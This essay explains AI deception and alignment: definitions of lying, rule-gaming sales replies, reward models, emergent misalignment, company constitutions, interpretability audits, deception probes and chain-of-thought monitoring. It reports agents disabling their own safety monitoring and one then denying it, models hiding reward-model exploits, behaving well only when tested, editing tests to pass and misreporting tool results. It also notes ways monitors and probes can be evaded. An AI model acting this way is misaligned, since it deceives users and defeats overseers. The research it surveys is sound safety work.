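Experimenters could use an interchange intervention to test the denial from the assistant that left out the cancellation fee. They would record its internal states while it was trying to mislead someone, then insert those states when asking whether it is deceiving the user. If the answer doesn't change, we can learn very little from its usual denial. If it does change, the experimenters should also insert states from a conversation that merely discussed deception, because the models that Singh and colleagues tested confused an unusual prompt with an altered state.

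Better self-knowledge would not by itself make the denials more honest. Lindsey notes that it might support more advanced deception, because a system that can represent its own aims accurately is better able to conceal them. An assistant that misleads people only out of habit could also truthfully deny any deceptive aim.

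## How a machine gets its goals: written rules and learned values

To write down the rule "do not deceive the user", developers need to define deception. They can instead train a network on examples of honest and dishonest replies without defining it, but then they can't be sure what the network has learned.

### Defining deception in logic

Logicians who study deception write B for "believes" and I for "intends". If a is the assistant and u is the user, Bₐ(p) means that the assistant believes p, and Iₐ(Bᵤ(p)) means that the assistant intends the user to believe p. A first definition covers plain lies:

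a asserts p to u, and Bₐ(not p)

Whether an assistant is lying depends on what it believes, not on whether its statement is true. Suppose the assistant believes that a contract has a cancellation fee and tells the user there is none, but the company abolished the fee that morning. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a logical study of lying, notes that philosophers have long recognised such cases, in which a liar accidentally tells the truth. It adds that AI applications of this branch of logic usually deal with knowledge instead of belief. A logic of knowledge alone can't describe a deceived user, because nobody can know something false.

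Adding the condition Iₐ(Bᵤ(p)) to the definition lets the assistant write fiction. A broader definition drops the assertion altogether:

a does m, and for some p, Bₐ(not p) and Iₐ(m causes Bᵤ(p))

Here m can be any act, including making a true statement or staying silent. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016), a survey of such definitions, agrees that deception doesn't require any departure from the truth. The table applies all three definitions to the same set of cases:

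| What the assistant does | A lie | A lie meant to be believed | Any act meant to cause a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the contract and says there is no fee | no | no | no |
| Plays a lying salesman in a story | yes | no | no |
| Says truthfully that most customers pay no fee, so that this one expects none | no | no | yes |
| Leaves out the fee so that the user will assume there is none | no | no | yes |
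| Bluffs in a card game that the user asked to play | yes | yes | yes |
| Leaves out the fee because the company asked for benefits only | no | no | no |

Even the broadest definition forbids the harmless bluff and allows the harmful omission in the last row. The developers can add an exception for games, but to prevent the omission they need a duty to disclose. Since no reply can contain everything, they then have to specify which facts are relevant.

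A symbolic program's beliefs are easier to define than its user's, because the program can look up its own beliefs in its database but has to guess the user's from the conversation. If lying requires believing that a statement is false, a program that never opens the contract can deny that there is a fee without lying, because it has no belief about the fee. One definition in the survey closes this gap by requiring only that the speaker not believe the statement.

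Relevance is harder. A natural definition is that a fact is relevant if learning it would change which option is best for the user. Say the contract is worth 100 more to the user than the next best offer, and leaving early costs 150. If c is the chance that the user will leave early, the contract's advantage is

100 − 150c

which is above zero as long as c is less than 2/3. A user with c = 0.5 has an advantage of 25 and should sign with or without the fee, so by this definition the fee is irrelevant. With c = 0.7 the advantage is −5, and the fee is relevant. The assistant seldom knows c. And the first user, who has an even chance of having to pay 150, could reasonably feel deceived on finding out.

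### A reply that obeys every rule

Suppose the developers settle on three rules:

1. Never assert anything you believe to be false.
2. Never act with the intention that the user believe something you believe to be false.
3. State every fact that would change the best choice for any likely customer.

A company then sets the program to sell as many contracts as the rules allow. The program tries thousands of wordings and keeps the ones that sell. The best-selling wording is a 60-page reply that mentions the cancellation fee on page 41.

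The reply satisfies the first rule because every sentence in it is true, and the third because it includes the fee along with everything else. It even satisfies the second, because the program chose the wording by its sales figures and has no representation of what customers believe, so it has no intention about their beliefs. Most customers still sign without learning that there is a fee, which the rules were meant to prevent.

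The developers could require the program to state important facts prominently, but they would then have to define "prominently". If they define it as within the first hundred words, the program may find that a hundred words of dense legal prose sell just as well. The wording of the rules is only part of the problem. The program also has the goal of making sales, which conflicts with the purpose of the rules, and it searches widely for replies that serve that goal. Without that goal, it would have no reason to put important facts on page 41.

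Narrower rules are easier to apply and check, but they cover fewer cases. The rule "Every summary of a contract must give the cancellation fee in its first sentence" would prevent the 60-page reply, but it doesn't help someone asking about the side effects of a medicine. Legislators accept this trade-off when they write detailed disclosure rules for particular products and leave the remaining cases to the judgement of courts.

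### Whether morality can be codified

Philosophers disagree about whether longer and better rules could ever be enough. Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism is the most radical view on the negative side. Marrone's critical paper *A particularistic moral mind* (2021) summarises it as holding that there are no general or universal moral principles, that acting morally does not consist in applying principles to cases, and that a moral agent is not a person who has principles.

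Dancy's main reason is that the same feature can count against an act in one situation and in its favour in another. The falsity of a statement usually counts against making it, but in a bluffing game it may be the reason to make it. Generalists, who believe in moral principles, can reply that the true principle is longer, perhaps "do not cause false beliefs in people who haven't agreed to it". A particularist expects that principle to have exceptions too. For example, a patient may agree to join a drug trial without knowing which pill is the sugar pill, and then ask the assistant which one it is.

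Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how moral knowledge could be something other than knowledge of principles. The philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) developed a detailed neural-network account of moral knowledge and learning. Training a network to sort examples moves the activation vectors for similar examples closer together, so each category occupies a region around a typical case, or prototype. On Churchland's account, children acquire prototypes of lying, cruelty and fair sharing from many examples, and they judge a new case by the prototype it most resembles. People can disagree because the same act resembles more than one prototype. For example, omitting a fee from a summary because the company said to do so partly resembles both lying and doing one's job.

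Churchland did not think this made moral philosophy unnecessary. A theory of the brain would explain how people acquire and use moral knowledge, but it would not be a theory of justice or a body of criminal law. Similarly, the prototype account gives developers who train an assistant a reason to think that examples can convey what deception is, but they still have to decide what counts as a good example.

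Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tested Dancy's suggestion with a small network. Guarini trained it on brief descriptions of one person killing another or letting another die, but gave it no moral principles. Each description included a motive or a consequence and was labeled permissible or impermissible. The simulations suggested that a network can classify cases in a non-trivial way without moral principles, which partly supports Dancy.

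Reclassifying cases was harder for Guarini's network. People often revise a moral judgement by comparing two cases, identifying the single respect in which they differ, and asking whether it matters. Someone who approves of one omission and condemns another may change one of the verdicts because they can't name a difference that justifies both. The network could not explicitly represent a reason or offer one, and its verdicts could change only if a person changed the training data. Guarini concluded that particularists may underestimate the role of some kinds of principle.

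Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* presents further networks of this kind and uses contributory standards, which count towards a verdict without settling it. An example is "the fact that a killing was in self-defence counts in its favour". Guarini is interested in standards that are surveyable, meaning short and simple enough for a person to take in. If such standards describe how a trained network arranges its cases, the network supports particularism less than it first seemed to, because something like principles describes what it learned, even though nobody gave it any principles.

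The experiment was too small and simplified to show that a network can acquire good moral judgement. The verdicts came from a person, so the network could at best reproduce that person's opinions. The finding about reclassification is also out of date. A current language model can compare two omissions in writing, name the difference and change its verdict, though the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that determine its behaviour.

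### Learning from ratings

Language models learn much of their conduct from pairs of replies in which a human rater has picked the better one. Developers can use these ratings to train a second network, called a reward model, to give each reply a score r, with this loss:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−d))), where d = r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply)

The expression inside the logarithm is the squeezing function from the four-unit network that learned about dogs and cats. Here it turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the rater would choose as they did. If the reward model gives the preferred reply 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, then d is −0.3, the probability is 0.43 and the loss is 0.85. Gradient descent raises the preferred reply's score and lowers the rejected one's. Once the gap reaches 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

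Next, the developers train the assistant to produce replies with high scores. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

r(reply) − β × log(new model's probability of the reply / old model's probability of the reply)

The number β sets the size of the penalty for a given amount of drift. Without the penalty, the assistant tends to find odd replies that the reward model overrates, much as the sales program found the 60-page reply.

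The reward model's loss depends only on the gap between the scores it gives two replies. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a rating records which reply is better, not whether either is good. If both replies conceal a fee, training still favours the more pleasant one.

The ratings also leave open what the assistant should care about. Imagine that in every training pair, the preferred reply states a fee that the raters have seen in the contract and the rejected reply conceals it. Three quite different dispositions fit these ratings:

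| Disposition | Fee that raters have seen | Fee that raters have missed | Side effect of a medicine that raters know about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user with true beliefs | states it | states it | states it |
| Say what raters will accept as true | states it | says there is none | states it |
| Point out fees | states it | states it | leaves it out |

If a reward model scores a reply 4 when it fits the disposition and 0 when it doesn't, the gap on every training pair is 4 and the loss is 0.018, whichever disposition it is. The loss therefore can't determine which disposition the assistant acquires. That depends on what the assistant learned earlier and on which disposition is easiest for gradient descent to reach, and the result could be a mixture. Li and Webb's networks presented the same difficulty on a small scale, since they gave the same answers by different internal means.

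Adding examples about medicines would rule out "point out fees" but not "say what raters will accept as true". Raters who have missed a fee will think the reply mentioning it is mistaken and choose the other one, so more ratings from the same people would teach the assistant to agree with them. The four-unit network recovered from its early mistake because every new example came with the right answer. Here the developers need better-informed raters, who are hard to find when the assistant knows more than the people rating it.

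### How far a learned value spreads

Researchers can also find out what a network has learned by training it on a narrow set of examples and seeing what else changes. The best-known result is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and no warning. The model learned to write insecure code. Unlike the original model, it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans.

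In a comparison, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a computer security class. Training on these examples didn't have the broad effect, which suggests that the effect came from what the original examples implied about the assistant. Giving someone a program with a hidden flaw is a form of deception, unless they asked for the flaw.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines the internals of models and describes the change as an erosion of their earlier safety training. If the same internal structures keep a model well behaved across many topics, fine-tuning that damages them on one topic will also affect its behavior on others. On this explanation, the model has lost a good disposition and need not have acquired bad goals.

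*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both DeepSeek or Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. The models mastered their training task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. A lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment, which is useful when a company offers fine-tuning but doesn't let customers stop partway. However, the effect tended to be more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), which is a concern because the models that matter most are large.

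Small details of the training data can also affect the results. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was mostly an effect of reply length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly move the models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They also found little evidence of a stable internal signature, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which training damages one mechanism.

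Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Most studies reuse the small set of questions from the original work, and a model that has merely become less capable can look misaligned on them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately across eight open models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour often differed greatly in how often they showed each kind, so the overall rate is a poor guide for a developer who wants an assistant that doesn't deceive.

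The most worrying of these results comes from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which reports that three remedies can seem to succeed and yet leave the model misaligned in certain contexts, especially ones that resemble the original bad examples. In those contexts, the model is as broadly misaligned as one that had no remedy. The remedies are mixing harmless examples into the bad data, training the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless replies, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unasked. An assistant that learned to mislead people from sales transcripts might pass every general honesty test and still do so in conversations that resemble those transcripts.

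Values can therefore spread from narrow examples, but researchers can't yet predict how far. A model that learns honesty from examples about contracts may also answer honestly about medicines, and a bad habit accidentally included in a few thousand examples may spread in the same way.

### Documents that a network has to interpret

Several AI companies now publish long documents describing how their models should behave. These documents, like instructions in a system prompt, resemble the rules of a symbolic program, but a neural network has to interpret their words.

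In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules" and tries to explain the rules it keeps. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out those rules itself and to find the best action in cases the rules don't cover. This is close to what a particularist would recommend, though Dancy would object to the hard constraints that remain. These include a ban on helping with biological weapons, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

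Azar also reported that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, to produce artificial training examples and rank replies. The document's wording therefore affects the final model through a network's interpretation of it. If that network takes "don't deceive the user" to cover false statements but not omissions, it will rank a summary that misleads by omission too highly, and the model will learn from that ranking.

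Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct on 14 September 2026, and the company described its guiding idea as "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and says a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence about how well a model would follow it.

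With a ranking, the developers decide in advance which requirement wins when two conflict, and outsiders can more easily tell whether the model broke the code. A ranking also makes it harder for a model to reason its way to an exception. Judgement handles unforeseen cases better, such as the bluffing game, but a model with poor judgement and no firm rules has little to stop it from acting badly. Anthropic's few hard constraints are a sensible compromise, because they apply where a mistake would be catastrophic and a legitimate exception is very unlikely.

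But a ranking only helps if the model detects a conflict. In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, weakened the company's own safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had an instruction not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and later treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The other was moving a program to a new system and removed the monitoring to make the result match a reference version. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

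A person who gave the first instruction would almost certainly have meant something like "don't bother my colleagues". The agent applied the words to a situation the person hadn't thought of, which is how symbolic programs go wrong when they apply rules literally. Yet the agent was a network, and networks are supposed to be better at understanding what people mean. A rule that places human control above the task might have led the agent to read the instruction more cautiously. But it might have made no difference if the agent had concluded that a human had authorised the change and that obeying respected human control.

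The second agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. This false statement was a lie, even by the narrowest definition in the table above, if the agent represented the removal as having happened, but an honest mistake if it had lost track of what it did. OpenAI thinks the incidents could be cases of "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. OpenAI is also trying to make monitoring harder for models to disable, a safeguard that doesn't depend on how a model interprets anything.

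### Whether learning makes alignment easier

In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope made an influential case for optimism in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Pope thinks that people form their values through a fairly simple process, and that networks form theirs in much the same way. Both the brain and a language model learn mainly by prediction, and a smaller amount of learning from reward directs what they have learned. People who learn this way usually end up with recognisably human values, although nobody wrote those values down for them.

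Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction for millions of years, yet it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. By analogy, training a network for one goal could produce a system that pursues another. Pope rejects the analogy because evolution shaped the human learning process and the brain's reward circuits, leaving each person to learn their own values from scratch, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts what a network has learned. People like ice cream because eating it activates their reward circuits, so he concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour.

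Pope also argues that it is much easier to train a network towards a goal if there is plenty of text in which people pursue that goal. Yudkowsky had used the example of an AI whose only goal is to duplicate a strawberry. Pope replies that nobody could raise a child to have only that goal either, and that there is no body of examples to learn it from. By contrast, human writing includes many examples of people being honest, being dishonest and arguing about the difference. A language model's training data contains many complaints about hidden fees, so the model can recognise what is wrong with the 60-page reply without a formula.

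Critics answered that "don't reward bad behaviour" assumes the problem is already solved. Developers would have to recognise bad behaviour every time, and raters who have missed the fee will reward the assistant that denies it. Pope had acknowledged that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward models without knowing exactly what those models reward. The system may also have had no opportunity to take some bad actions during training. Similarly, ice cream didn't exist while our taste for sugar and fat was evolving, so nothing in that environment could separate a taste for nourishing food from a taste for ice cream.

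They also disagree about how reliable a method has to be. Yudkowsky compares alignment to computer security, where an attacker will find the one flaw in a system. Pope objects that gradient descent, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to defeat the people using it, so a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says the aim is to avoid creating one. That is a fair point about training, but it is less reassuring when a company runs millions of copies of one model, because if that model's training went wrong, every copy has the same flaw.

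Pope's argument is strongest on whether a network can learn what deception is. The attempt to define deception in logic needed several patches and still failed, whereas a language model can sort the cases in the table above without a definition. But a model can have the concept and not act on it. An assistant that tells raters what they will accept may need to understand deception very well, since it has to track both the truth and what the raters believe.

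One of Pope's own observations helps the other side. Pope thinks that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. Language models are trained to predict text, but they show no sign of trying to make their text predictable. By the same reasoning, training an assistant to score well on honesty needn't give it the goal of being honest. Pope expects it to learn a range of roughly human values instead, including honesty. Most people with such values are honest most of the time, but some of them still mislead others, for example by putting a fee deep in a long contract.

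## How people can check what a machine is doing

A model can have the concept of deception and still deceive people, so developers need a way to check what it is doing. When they know the truth, they can compare the model's replies with it. Otherwise, they have to examine how the system arrived at a reply, and what they can examine is very different in a symbolic program than in a network.

### When readable rules are hard to follow

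MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, could display the rules behind any of its advice. William Clancey tried to use those rules to teach medical students and found that they left out much of what a student needs. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently discolour growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule, for example when the infection is more dangerous than the discolouration. Another rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. This order prevents the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, but the program doesn't record that this is why the age check comes first.

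A rule-based system gets harder to check as it grows. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure the computers its customers ordered. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that after seven years XCON had about 6,200 rules, roughly half of which changed every year. It still performed well, but its engineers found it increasingly hard to modify. Each rule acts when its conditions match the contents of a shared memory, and its action changes that memory for the other rules. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs could interact.

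A symbolic assistant could mislead people in the same way. Suppose one rule classifies a charge as minor if fewer than a tenth of customers pay it, and another drops minor items from summaries. Neither rule is about deception, but together they leave the cancellation fee out of the summary. But an auditor who finds a misleading summary can trace it back to these two rules, then search the program for every other rule that drops something. XCON's engineers could always find out what their program had done, although they struggled to predict its behavior.

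### The case for understanding the design

Developers can also read a network's weights, which are numbers in a file. In the four-unit network that learned about dogs and cats, people could interpret the weight of −0.09 because someone had named the input it came from. Nobody names the units inside a language model, and many of them respond to several unrelated things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected to this kind of opacity since long before language models became useful, though not out of loyalty to symbolic AI. His November 2008 blog post *Logical or Connectionist AI?* called the choice between the two a marketing success. He argued that connectionists had presented the failures of logic-based AI as evidence for their own method, when ten thousand failures show only that those ten thousand systems didn't work. He gave examples that fit neither side. Bayesian networks, which calculate with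 probabilities, can run in parallel and learn from data, yet people can prove them correct from the axioms of probability. He had also seen a robot learn to run in about a minute using a network of about twenty neurons. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the robot's builders knew how the whole network worked.

He even thought an ordinary trained network easier to analyse than some logic programs, because more of the thinking takes place on a chip, where people can inspect it. A program that reasons about Socrates relies on a person having typed in that Socrates is human, and it doesn't record that person's reasons. Clancey had found much the same in MYCIN.

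Yudkowsky criticized people who considered ignorance an advantage. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* recounts his conversation with someone who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky answered that not knowing how a network works is a fact about the person, so it can't be what makes the network work. He added that people who build an AI without understanding it have no grounds for predicting that it will do anything good.

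In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this objection to current systems, which they call grown, not crafted. Engineers understand gradient descent, but they don't understand the billions of numbers, or weights, that it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to parents who have their child's complete DNA sequence but can't work out from it what the child will think or want. Many different aims could produce the good behaviour that training rewards. If nobody can tell from the weights which aim a system has, nobody can rule out that it will act on a bad one when it becomes powerful enough for mistakes to be irreversible.

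In a 2023 essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares expected the fastest route to more powerful AI systems to reveal little about how they work. He warned that research into how they work would probably make them more capable well before it made them safe. He also warned that until this science matures, institutions can't reliably tell real solutions from fake ones.

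### Was a cleaner design possible?

These arguments suggest that the field chose the wrong approach and could have built a more comprehensible kind of AI. Zack M. Davis expressed this hope in the prologue to *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* (2026). A believable approach to alignment, Davis wrote, would rest on "a deep mechanistic understanding of both intelligence and human values". Engineers would know what each part of the brain contributes and could write code to do the same work. Developers instead write a document describing the character they want and train a network on it. Davis accepts that networks have learned human concepts surprisingly well, but doubts that the match is exact enough to hold up under a powerful search for plans that the network rates highly.

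A commenter replied to the post on LessWrong that no such clean design was ever available, citing in part the failure of rule-based AI. Fetching milk from the fridge is a simple task, but before a robot can apply any rule, something has to turn the raw image of the room into the right symbols, and better rules don't help with that step. The commenter credits this point to Allen Newell, who made it in his last lecture.

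The commenter then compares networks with office software. The computer scientist Alan Kay has complained that Microsoft Windows and Office together take about 400 million lines of code, which he blames on bad engineering. The commenter used to agree, but now thinks that compact programs, such as the typesetting program TeX, stay compact by making their users follow strict rules. Word lets people put almost anything anywhere on a page, so its code has to cover all the resulting cases. A model of everything people write has to cover many more. The commenter concludes that the only short description of a language model is the recipe for making one, and that the rest is a huge collection of facts and habits, hopelessly mixed up with the machinery that uses them.

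A system that correctly answers a million independent yes-or-no questions has to store at least a million bits, whether in rules or in weights. A capable system must therefore be large, but a large system can still be easy to check. Anyone can check an entry in a telephone directory, for example. Whether people can sort and label a network's contents is a separate question.

One reader in the discussion pointed out that researchers do find clean mathematical structure inside networks, such as in how they represent the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models place the seven days in order around a circle. Adding three days means turning three sevenths of the way round. In two models, the researchers could change the answer to a question about days by moving the activations to another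 point on the circle. The reader conceded that the rest of the network is still poorly understood.

Another reader disputed the comparison with Word. The reader said that Word's programmers reuse a modest number of simple components, such as parsers, and that most of the messy detail matters only locally. Someone who understands the components can change one part of the program without learning the rest. The reader added that nobody can do this with a large language model, let alone write one by hand.

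The original commenter granted that people can understand individual phenomena in a network, but thought that some networks may have no summary much shorter than their weights. On this view, developers can hope to guarantee only that a system will end up somewhere in a general region, not that it will reach exact coordinates as a rocket can. The reader who had raised the days of the week found this alarming, because it would mean that people can never understand such a system well enough to hand control to it. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept nearly all of this reply and still reach their own conclusion, because the case for not building very powerful systems gets stronger if no clean design exists.

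Several premises here are empirical. One is that nothing much smaller could do what a large language model does. Newer models often match older ones many times their size, so a model's number of weights is a poor guide to the minimum needed, although the newer models are networks too. Another is that stored facts can't be separated from the procedures that use them. On simple tasks they partly can, since the three-stage circuit in Llama3-70B works on randomly chosen words, and the equation fitted to GPT-OSS treats words and their roles as separate terms. It is also an empirical question whether understanding many parts of a network lets anyone predict the whole, and so far there is little evidence that it does.

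In a reply to Soares's essay, John David Pressman identified the crux as how much understanding people should demand before they trust a system. He argued that anyone who refuses to trust a complex system without analysing its parts would also have to refuse to trust humans with greatly enhanced intelligence. He also considers networks sturdier than their critics assume. When researchers disable one part of a network, later parts often correct the error without any retraining.

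This robustness to damage makes accidents less worrying, but a network with a bad goal would be just as hard to disrupt. Robustness also makes networks harder to inspect. If an experimenter disables a component and nothing changes, the component may have been irrelevant, or another part may have taken over its function.

### Features, circuits and audits

Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing labels. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes a layer's activation vector x as a combination of a few items from a long list:

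a = max(0, Wx + b), and x is approximately Va + c

Each number in a measures how strongly one item, or feature, is present, and the matching column of V is that feature's direction in the layer. Gradient descent adjusts W, V, b and c to keep the approximation close while penalising the sum of the numbers in a, which pushes most of them to zero. The researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and name the feature for what they guess the passages have in common, such as "Texas".

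A circuit is a set of features that affect one another in producing an output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces several circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, rather than just recalling a sentence about Dallas.

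The method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It studies a more readable substitute for the network, and the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), reports that the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The researchers add correction terms to make up the difference on a particular prompt, but nobody knows what they represent. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier tokens and not others, which is sometimes the most interesting part.

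Labelled features aren't always the best tool for a safety check. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared classifiers based on sparse-autoencoder features with a plain linear probe on the activations for detecting prompts with harmful intent. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), they reported that the probe did better, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team then made sparse-autoencoder research a lower priority. A company can do without labelled features if it only wants to detect a known kind of problem, but it needs them when it doesn't know what to look for.

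*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a situation. The researchers trained a model to exploit 52 supposed flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. An introspection adapter later exposed some of this model's quirks. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden aim, partly with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. The successful teams' results weren't due to interpretability alone, because they could also search the training data, which contained documents about the flaws. All four teams also knew beforehand that something was wrong with the model.

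Anthropic has since used such methods on models before releasing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during safety tests that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well only for that reason. The model's system card, a report published alongside its release, describes how researchers found internal representations related to being tested and suppressed them (2025). Bad behaviour then became more common in some of the tests. Researchers couldn't have learned this from the replies alone. It matters for the assistant that must not deceive its user, because an assistant might disclose cancellation fees only when a conversation looks like an honesty test.

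The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes another case. A tool returned an unexpected answer to a calculation, and the model reported a different number as the tool's result. Researchers traced the computation and found that the model had worked out its own answer before using the tool, and had drawn on that answer when writing its report. This told them where the false statement came from, but they would need more evidence to call it a lie, since that depends on whether the model also represented the tool's answer as different from the one it gave.

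In all of these studies, researchers found a state and showed that changing it changed the output. Nobody can yet show that a deployed model contains no mechanism for deceiving users. The methods cover only part of the computation on the prompts someone chose to examine, and a model might use a different mechanism in the rest of the computation or on other prompts.

### A lie detector and its false alarms

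If a company suspects that its assistant misleads people, it can train a probe to recognise deception in the model's activations. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They collected activations while the model followed instructions to be honest or dishonest about simple facts, and fitted weights w that separate the two. To score a new reply, they averaged w · x over its tokens, where x is a token's activation vector. They then tested the probe in situations unlike those used for training, including one where the model concealed insider trading from its manager and another where it deliberately did badly on a test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

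That sounds nearly good enough to rely on, but most replies are honest. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 replies and 100 of them are deceptive:

| | Deceptive replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 |

Fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. The probe would still be useful, because the company's reviewers could read about 1,100 replies instead of 100,000 and find nearly all the deceptive ones. But it would be a poor basis for blocking replies automatically or telling a customer that the assistant had lied.

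These figures also depend on the probe working as well on fee omissions as it did in the researchers' tests. The probe was trained on replies in which the model had been explicitly instructed to be dishonest. An assistant that leaves out fees because its training rewarded cheerful summaries may have no comparable internal state for the probe to detect. The company could add examples of harmful omissions to the probe's training data, but someone would first have to find them by comparing summaries with contracts.

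Any check of this kind also becomes less useful once developers train against it. If they penalise the assistant whenever the probe responds, gradient descent can reduce the penalty by making the assistant more honest or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects dishonesty. A cautious developer would reserve at least one probe for testing.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Like the record a symbolic program leaves, this reasoning is a series of steps that a person can read without knowing anything about neural networks, but it may not show how the model reached its answer. When a symbolic program derives "someone chases cats" from "dogs chase cats", the recorded lines are the computation, and the program couldn't have reached the conclusion without the premise. A network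 computes each token from everything before it, including the original question, so it can write six lines of reasoning in ordinary language and then base its answer on a direct association with the question that doesn't appear in those lines.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a small example of a model giving a plausible explanation that had little connection to what it had computed. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the total, and the other works out that the last digit is 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

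In that case the explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have caused it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning that comes before the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. If a model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now well behind the best, but the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete and still omit what decided the answer.

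A transformer has no loop within a single pass, so a long calculation has to go through the tokens it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and some forty other researchers from rival companies, universities and government institutes, argues from this limit that if a harmful plan is complicated enough, the model has to write part of it down, where a person or another model can read it. For easier tasks the model doesn't need the text, but what it writes may still tend to reveal what it is doing.

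The evidence from difficult tasks is fairly encouraging. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made tasks too hard for models to do without written reasoning. The models then struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor unless they had considerable help. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another that was learning to write programs. The model being trained sometimes cheated, for instance by changing the code so that the tests would pass whatever the program did. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions and final output.

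An assistant can avoid telling a customer about a cancellation fee without any planning or calculation, so its written reasoning need not refer to the fee. Monitoring that reasoning works much better when the assistant has to keep up a false story over a long negotiation while tracking what the customer has already found out.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because ordinary development could destroy it. If a model learns only from whether its final answers succeed, its reasoning may stop being readable English. Companies may adopt designs that reason in vectors without writing anything down. They may also be tempted to train the reasoning to look good. The paper recommends that developers measure how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

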